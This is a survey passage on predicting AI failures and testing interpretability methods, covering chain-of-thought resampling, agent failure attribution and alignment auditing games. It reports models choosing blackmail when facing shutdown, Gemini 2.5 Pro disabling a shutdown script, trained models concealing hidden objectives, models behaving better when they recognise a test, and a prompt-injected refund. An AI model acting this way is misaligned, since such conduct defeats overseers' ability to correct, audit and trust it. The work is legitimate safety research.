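Measuring small elicitation probabilities by sampling takes many samples. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, 500 samples would usually contain no harmful answers. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by changing the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this version and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. With this method, 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The estimate uses the model's internals to find harmful answers, but it doesn't depend on an explanation of why the model gives them.

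Another approach is to change the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model to bring its highest risk scores closer to the line that the extreme-value method fits. It applies this training signal to a task only when that would lower the task's risk score, so that the model doesn't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

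### What past behaviour cannot reveal

Two models can agree on every tested input and still differ on new ones, as the bracket models trained by Li and colleagues did. A forecast based only on the test outputs must be the same for both models, so it will be wrong for at least one of them where they differ.

Behavioural forecasts are also of limited use for repairing a model. The ratings by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues might show that a model fails when a problem requires too much logical reasoning, but they don't show which part of the network causes the failure or whether changing that part would affect anything else.

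### Comparing the two approaches fairly

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues write that estimates of a model's uncertainty, some of which require access to its internals, do no better than external predictors. They cite earlier work for this claim and did not test it themselves. Huang and colleagues found that probes on causal variables often beat the model's own confidence on altered prompts, but they did not compare the probes with a predictor trained on the prompt's text. That comparison matters because, in the AIMO challenge, Ishraq and colleagues found that the words of a problem alone ranked cases almost as well as probes on the activations did.

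A fair test would give both approaches the same model, the same examples of its successes and failures, and the same amount of computation, including the computation used to find the explanation. If training a sparse autoencoder takes as much computation as running the model on a million inputs, the behavioural forecaster should be allowed a million extra outputs. PredictaBoard could host part of such a test, since its rules allow predictors to use the model's activations on a question but not its answer. The results should also include the computation used per prediction, because a predictor that uses activations has to run the model on the question, whereas a text-based predictor does not.

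The most informative result would be how much the internals add to the best behavioural predictor:

gain = score using behaviour and internals − score using behaviour alone

Researchers should compare behavioural and interpretability-based predictions separately on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because the better method may differ between the two. They should choose the unfamiliar inputs in advance and withhold them from both methods. For rare failures, the baseline should be an extreme-value forecast rather than a simple count of failures in a small sample. The test should also include some models that behave alike on familiar inputs but differently on the withheld ones. A method that reliably tells those models apart must be using information that their past outputs don't contain.

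## Sampled reasoning, agents and the deployed system

A forecast based on a chatbot's past outputs reflects everything that helped produce them. Most explanations of a model's internals cover much less. An attribution graph, for example, explains a single forward pass, the calculation that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. Writing a phishing email takes hundreds of forward passes. Software around the model picks each token and may also run searches, store notes or consult other models.

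### Models and systems

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the network that produces the probabilities a model and the software that uses it a system. Even a model with a rule for picking tokens is a system. They argue that "only systems behave", because only systems act in the world.

Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to the right one-word answer to a question and 40% to a wrong one. A system that samples one answer is wrong 40% of the time, one that takes the majority of five sampled answers is wrong 32% of the time, and one that always takes the most likely answer is never wrong on this question. The same explanation of why the model assigns 60% to the right answer applies to all three systems.

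Anyone who knows the rule for picking answers can close this gap with arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect more trouble with systems that repeatedly process their own outputs or store part of their reasoning outside the model. A feature might then be only a pointer to something elsewhere in the system, such as a file of notes. Groups of interacting models may be even harder to understand, just as studying one bird may not explain the movements of a flock.

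Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue about what could go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does. They regard interpretability's focus on single models as a historical accident and see room for a new field that explains systems.

### How errors grow over many steps

An agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, for instance by clicking through a website. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one error ruins the task, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

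H = ln s / ln p

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it would let the agent complete tasks about ten times as long at the same overall success rate.

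The formula fails if errors are correlated. Suppose the agent still averages 99% per step, but makes no errors on half of its tasks and succeeds at 98% of steps on the rest. It then completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. The formula also fails if the agent can correct its errors. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors would complete about 90% of these tasks.

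Real models can also do worse than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. When they inserted wrong totals into the conversation, models made more errors on later turns. Accuracy also fell as the conversation grew longer when all the earlier totals were correct, though by less. Earlier errors had little effect on models that reason before answering.

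Researchers measure the length of realistic tasks by how long they take a person. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Tasks that it completes 80% of the time should then be about a third as long as those it completes half the time, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, had found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long.

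Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length cannot establish that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. In an example with two kinds of task, 43% of runs fail in the first 100 steps and only another 6% in the next 100, although the error rate on each task never changes. Fewer runs fail later because those on the difficult tasks have already failed. For curves like METR's, the risk within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

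Zhao then tested whether the same steps are equally hard in a longer task. Qwen3-8B worked through a chain of small sums, either 24 or 48 steps long, with the same first 24 steps in both versions. It got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Accuracy also dropped in three further experiments, one with a different model. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of the drop. Even a precise error rate for a step may therefore be wrong when that step is part of a longer task.

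### Resampling a chain of thought

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, often hundreds of sentences long, before they answer. The same question can produce many different chains. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence matters by rerunning the model from that point:

1. Keep the chain up to sentence i, and let the model continue 100 times from just before that sentence.
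2. Keep only the continuations whose next sentence differs in meaning from the original.
3. Let the model continue 100 times from just after the original sentence.
4. Compare the two sets of final answers.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

importance = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

where p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If the sentence raises the chance of the right answer from 20% to 80%, and there is only one wrong answer, the result is 0.83.

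Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 chains from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on ten maths problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had more influence than those that did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, ranks calculations highest. But a calculation may be inevitable once the model has a plan, in which case resampling attributes the influence to the plan.

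One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit converts to four binary digits, so the model was initially on track to answer 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 110, which has only three digits. In sentence 13, the model started converting the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching 19 rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal the importance of this sentence, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

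A model may also restate an idea after researchers remove it, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the chain. They studied the blackmail test described earlier, in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down. They used 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models.

Some chains contained statements like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail (their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003), even though a reader would naturally take them as the motive. They were also the easiest kind of sentence to remove. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. Macar and colleagues caution that the models could still have an internal drive for self-preservation that the statements about survival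 don't reflect.

An experiment with handwritten edits could wrongly suggest that the chain of thought has little influence. When the researchers inserted handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail, the effects were mostly small. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point worked much better, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

Sometimes no single sentence in a chain of thought is responsible for the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected the chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first few sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and this increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small choices, such as whether to reconsider,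 and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, replaced the divergence with a simpler measure called advantage:

advantage = P(original answer, with the step) − P(original answer, before the step)

Unlike the divergence, this measure shows whether a step moved the model towards or away from its answer, and it ignores shifts among other answers. A step counted as consequential if, based on 50 continuations per step, it very probably changed the chance of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps in maths solutions by the small model Qwen3-1.7B qualified.

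These steps are hard to recognise by reading. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first remark had no effect, but the second raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues trained language models to find consequential steps from the text and examined the 0.5% of steps that the models rated highest. In solutions that ended in a wrong answer, 55–60% of these steps were consequential, which was about as high as possible given the noise in the measurements. In correct solutions, only 8–16% were.

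In a test with moral questions, adding a hint to the prompt cut the share of reasoning chains with any consequential step from 58% to 15%. Macar and colleagues found a gradual effect, but they removed the hint before measuring, so the two results may not conflict. With the hint still in the prompt, the model would probably reach the hinted answer whatever it wrote next.

Resampling takes a lot of computation. Chains in the study by Bogdan and colleagues averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations for each sentence takes 14,400 continuations per chain, and the results explain only that chain on one prompt. To look for wider patterns, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains for each version of eight job applications, resampled each sentence once and grouped similar sentences. For example, statements that the candidate was overqualified tended to lead to rejection. On average,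 77.5% of the difference in decisions between a typically Black woman's name and a typically White man's name was associated with which groups of sentences appeared. This is a step towards explaining overall behaviour, although the researchers had chosen applications on which the model's decisions varied.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

The same approach can be used on an agent's actions. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and sends the money. The responsible step is the decision to obey, not the later payment. On one benchmark, language models that read transcripts of failed runs identify the responsible step only about 14% of the time.

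Shah's method redoes one step, lets the agent continue from there many times, and compares the results with the original outcome. This also redoes every later step, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore blames the last step that still changes the outcome when redone. When a failure needs two mistakes, Shah divides the blame between them using Shapley values. This division was almost exact in an artificial example, but Shah tested the method only on artificial cases and simulated tools.

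*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows how misleading the comparison with the original outcome can be. In an artificial four-step process, steps 1 and 3 do nothing. Step 2 retrieves a 0 or a 1 at random, and step 4 copies it correctly 90% of the time. The outcome is the average of the values from steps 2 and 4. The table is for a run in which both values were 1. Its last column gives the advantage, calculated with the average outcome instead of the chance of an answer.

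| Step | Drop when redone | Drop when redone with the same later randomness | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Irrelevant | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieves the value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3. Irrelevant | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Copies the value | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first method cannot distinguish step 1 from step 2. Mahale solves this by reusing the original run's random numbers for all later steps, which gives irrelevant steps a score of exactly zero. However, in the 10% of runs where step 4 copies wrongly, step 2 also scores zero, because its two effects on the outcome cancel. Advantage avoids both problems here because it compares two averages over possible continuations, rather than one average with a single outcome. In a run with a wrong copy, a retrieved 1 would still score 0.45.

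No form of resampling can show how much a step contributed if the agent takes that step every time, because resampling produces the same step again. Investigators need detailed records to replay a run, including the random numbers if they use Mahale's method. The European Union has postponed its record-keeping rules for many high-risk AI systems until December 2027, but a right to an explanation has applied since August 2026.

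### Looking inside an agent

Few researchers have applied internal explanations to agents in realistic settings. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, report that earlier work used toy environments or fixed inputs, and that no benchmark exists for testing such explanations. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an agent on live websites, giving it a list of the available actions at each step. In 300 runs it attempted 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them were not on the list. For example, it would try to type into a search box on a page that had none.

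| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, before the agent writes its action | AUROC of 0.80 |
| Steering along a probe's direction | Fixes 85% of invented actions, spoils 7% of valid ones |
| Strengthening or weakening selected components | Fixes at most 8.9% of invented actions |
| Ready-made sparse autoencoder | No clearly relevant features |

If the steering results held for all the actions, the share of invented ones would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. But both the probes and steering worked much worse when the researchers changed the list's text format, so the direction partly reflected the format. A simple program could catch every invented action by checking it against the list, though it would not supply a better action.

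The researchers could not find a circuit for the error. Its causes seemed to be spread over many components, and the relevant part of the input varied. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element, and could recover that element from its history when the researchers corrupted the list. Activation patching needs two runs that differ in one controlled way, and such pairs were hard to create. When the researchers deleted the agent's chosen action from the list, the agent invented one only 38% of the time, and after one step the two runs were too different to compare.

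These measurements concern individual actions. They don't show how an early mistake affects the rest of a run, or how often steering would help the agent finish its task.

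## Testing explanations by what they help auditors find

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, but an auditor checking a model before its release usually doesn't know what to look for. The model might have a bad habit or a hidden goal that nobody has noticed, and an explanation is useful to auditors if it helps them find such a problem.

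Researchers test explanations of a model with auditing games. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find the flaw without being told what it is. If auditors find it more often with an interpretability tool than only by talking to the model, the tool has probably given them accurate information about the model.

### The 2025 auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They gave a model the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this. One symptom was that the model recommended bottled water too often. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. But four teams are too few to show which tools helped, and a team that knows the objective cannot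 repeat the game.

Researchers can have AI agents replay the game as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes agents that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, an agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then checked and found that it did. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and agents often fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

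Anthropic found that using interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning the game. However, it had also used this game to develop the agents, so their success rates may not hold for other models.

The interpretability tools may also have succeeded largely because of the training data. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes the criticism that SAEs in the original game were mostly a way to search for incriminating training documents. An auditor can pick a suspicious feature and read the documents on which it fires most strongly. That works well if some of those documents reveal the objective, but there may be no such documents for a goal that arises by accident.

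A later method, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), does not need the documents. It trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary words, and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. As with an SAE, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction. The trained autoencoders explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

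This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and some of their details are false. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might include a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to general themes, and to claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens.

Agents with these descriptions found the root cause of the hidden-objective model's behaviour without seeing its training data. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, agents with an SAE or with no access to the internals failed, also without the training data. Another Anthropic method covered in the newsletter finds the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce later. For the hidden-objective model, these words included "reward" and "bias", even on unrelated prompts.

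### AuditBench

One model is a narrow basis for comparing tools. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using four different methods to instil each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations, while others, such as giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, appear only in particular situations.

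Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. The milder version of this training used examples of evasive answers, and the stronger version also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. After a fixed amount of investigation, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, or 896 times per tool. The table gives some of the results.

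| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts and collects the results. None of these tools requires access to the model's internals.

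The five tools that did use internals were two kinds of steering, an SAE, the logit lens (which reads intermediate activations as predictions of the next token) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, agents did three to four percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

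The best tool, text completion with a helper, worked well only on the models trained on documents. It succeeded in 87% and 83% of attempts on the two groups of those models, which implies about 31% on the models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

All these figures measure recall. The agent makes ten guesses whatever it finds, and the score isn't lowered by wrong ones. In a real audit, somebody would have to check every guess.

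### Why informative tools may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools by first checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. This takes much less work than running whole investigations, but tools that did well on these checks often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When the agent could prefill the model's answers, it often began them with words that the model would probably have written anyway.

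A tool can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults. Agents that read Petri's reports asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. They found deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the reports. But they found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without them.

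In other cases, agents had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

The SAE did help with a model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI. Features related to AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, and it found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the SAE. But the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs using prefilling with a helper. So a feature description can be accurate and help an auditor, but still be less useful than a simpler method.

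The size of the gap depends on the investigator as well as the tool. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of the same evidence.

### What a planted flaw can show

Planted flaws allow researchers to count the failures of an audit. With an ordinary model, nobody knows how many flaws the auditors missed. This matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose that 10% of models have a serious hidden flaw, and that an audit finds a fraction s of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a flaw is

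0.1(1 − s) / [0.1(1 − s) + 0.9]

If s is 86.6%, the best result on AuditBench's document-trained models, a clean audit lowers the chance from 10% to 1.5%. If s is 22.2%, the average across tools on the hardest group, a clean audit lowers the chance only to 8.0%.

It is hard to know which value applies to a flaw that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its representations. A flaw that develops gradually over ordinary training could be more spread out. But developers may not have trained their model to hide a natural flaw, which would make the flaw easier to find. AuditBench shows that the training method matters a great deal, but its 14 behaviours are not a random sample of the flaws that real models have.

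The ranking of tools on AuditBench may also not hold for other kinds of flaw. Methods based on conversation did best there, but Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which auditors without access to internals could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Auditors who find a flaw also need to measure how often it appears. If they discover that a model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, they still have to run it on many such discussions. Anthropic built a second agent to design such tests, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with a specified behaviour from models without it.

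OpenAI has tested a method for predicting misbehaviour on flaws that arose naturally. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, OpenAI had new models write new replies in about 1.3 million real conversations before release. It then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates after release. The predictions were typically within a factor of 1.5. The only new kind of misbehaviour in the period was "calculator hacking", which the method would have revealed before release. The method cannot detect behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Researchers could test interpretability tools the same way, by having auditors record their predictions before a release and checking them afterwards.

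### Interpretability in assessments of real models

Developers report their safety tests in system cards, which accompany new models, and in separate risk reports. Interpretability has only recently become part of this evidence. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk* points out that Anthropic's first pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in 2025, used no interpretability evidence.

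Its main use so far has been to check whether models behave well only because they recognise a test. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations linked to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

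The experiment gives a good reason to distrust the 0%, but the 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because steering can have side effects. Several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail anyone.

In 2026, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their autoencoder to the model's activations during tests and searched the resulting descriptions for signs that it suspected a test. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that the rate of these signs was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned in its written output that it might be in a test. The rate was 4% in ordinary use, where the signs were presumably false alarms.

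A rate just above 5% would hardly differ from the false-alarm rate, so the count of ten tests alone is not strong evidence. The signs also became less common when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic, which is more convincing. However, nobody can check the result against the model's actual beliefs.

Another finding from the same audit was easier to confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model thought the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

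METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the wider case for Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's alignment assessment, which combined interpretability with simulated scenarios, monitoring and outside tests, had found no evidence of dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's further claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. It thought the model might recognise the tests, and noted that the assessment had missed some less serious misbehaviour.

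METR did not rate the interpretability evidence separately. It agreed that the overall risk was very low, and was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, again uses an alignment assessment to argue that unknown severe misalignment is unlikely, and lists models' awareness of being tested among the limitations. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their check of this argument as fairly light. They relied only on the report and did not have the level of access that Anthropic has since announced for outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but made no redactions.

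### What should count as success

Lee and colleagues want interpretability to meet the standards of other sciences, and connect each standard to a use. Developers need falsifiable claims to repair a fault, because they have to know whether they have found its cause. Auditors need reproducible claims to detect faulty reasoning behind answers that look correct. Anticipating failures that no test has yet revealed requires predictive claims.

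One of their examples is a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In popular datasets, a model could often guess the answer from only one of the two sentences. But later work found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use this shortcut. Test scores could not show whether a model used the shortcut, because a model could score well either way.

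These standards are better suited to an auditor's conclusions than to the clues that lead to them. The description of Opus 4.6's activations did not have to be accurate in every detail to lead researchers to the faulty training data. They could then confirm the problem in the data without relying on the description.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind judges methods by what they achieve. In a post, the team recommends choosing a practical task that stands in for a larger safety goal, then trying the simplest methods first. Examples of such tasks include auditing games and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but concluded that it had learned far more from trying to use SAEs.

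In one case, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that conflicting instructions caused the behaviour. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals.

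The team acknowledges that researchers can optimise too much for a stand-in task. For example, a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by recognising statements such as "I should lie now", but still miss any deception the model doesn't state. The team also asks for stronger justification when a study uses a model with a planted flaw, because the results may reflect quirks of that model.

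Critics think this approach rewards the wrong research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability must always beat simpler methods, the work that survives will be whatever beats them, whether or not it produces understanding. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for trying to understand networks fully. It compares practical methods to fixing a program by changing settings until it works. Such a fix may later fail without warning, but someone who understands the cause of the problem can tell when the fix will stop working. That understanding matters because future models may differ greatly from current ones.

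The post also describes progress since the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. In newer models, the OpenAI team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained these models from scratch to have few connections, so the result does not show that existing models have such simple explanations. Every current method scores zero by the strictest measures the author can think of.

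One reply to the post argues that full understanding is unattainable, because to be certain of the answer to even one question about a model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer. Another reply defends the ambitious approach, arguing that practical methods may stop working when developers rely on them. If developers keep adjusting a model until a warning sign disappears, they may remove the sign but leave the fault, whereas someone who understood the cause could remove the fault itself.

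AuditBench gives both sides some support. Simple methods did best overall, as the Google DeepMind team would expect. But they barely helped on the hardest models, and the team itself advises developing new methods where simple ones have failed. Tools that used internals did no better on those models, so the case for deeper understanding depends on methods that don't yet exist.

Another reader of the ambitious post, a mathematician, asks whether researchers might find a valid explanation for every small region of the data and still have none for the model as a whole. An auditor with only these local explanations would have to work out which region a new input belonged to before using any of them.
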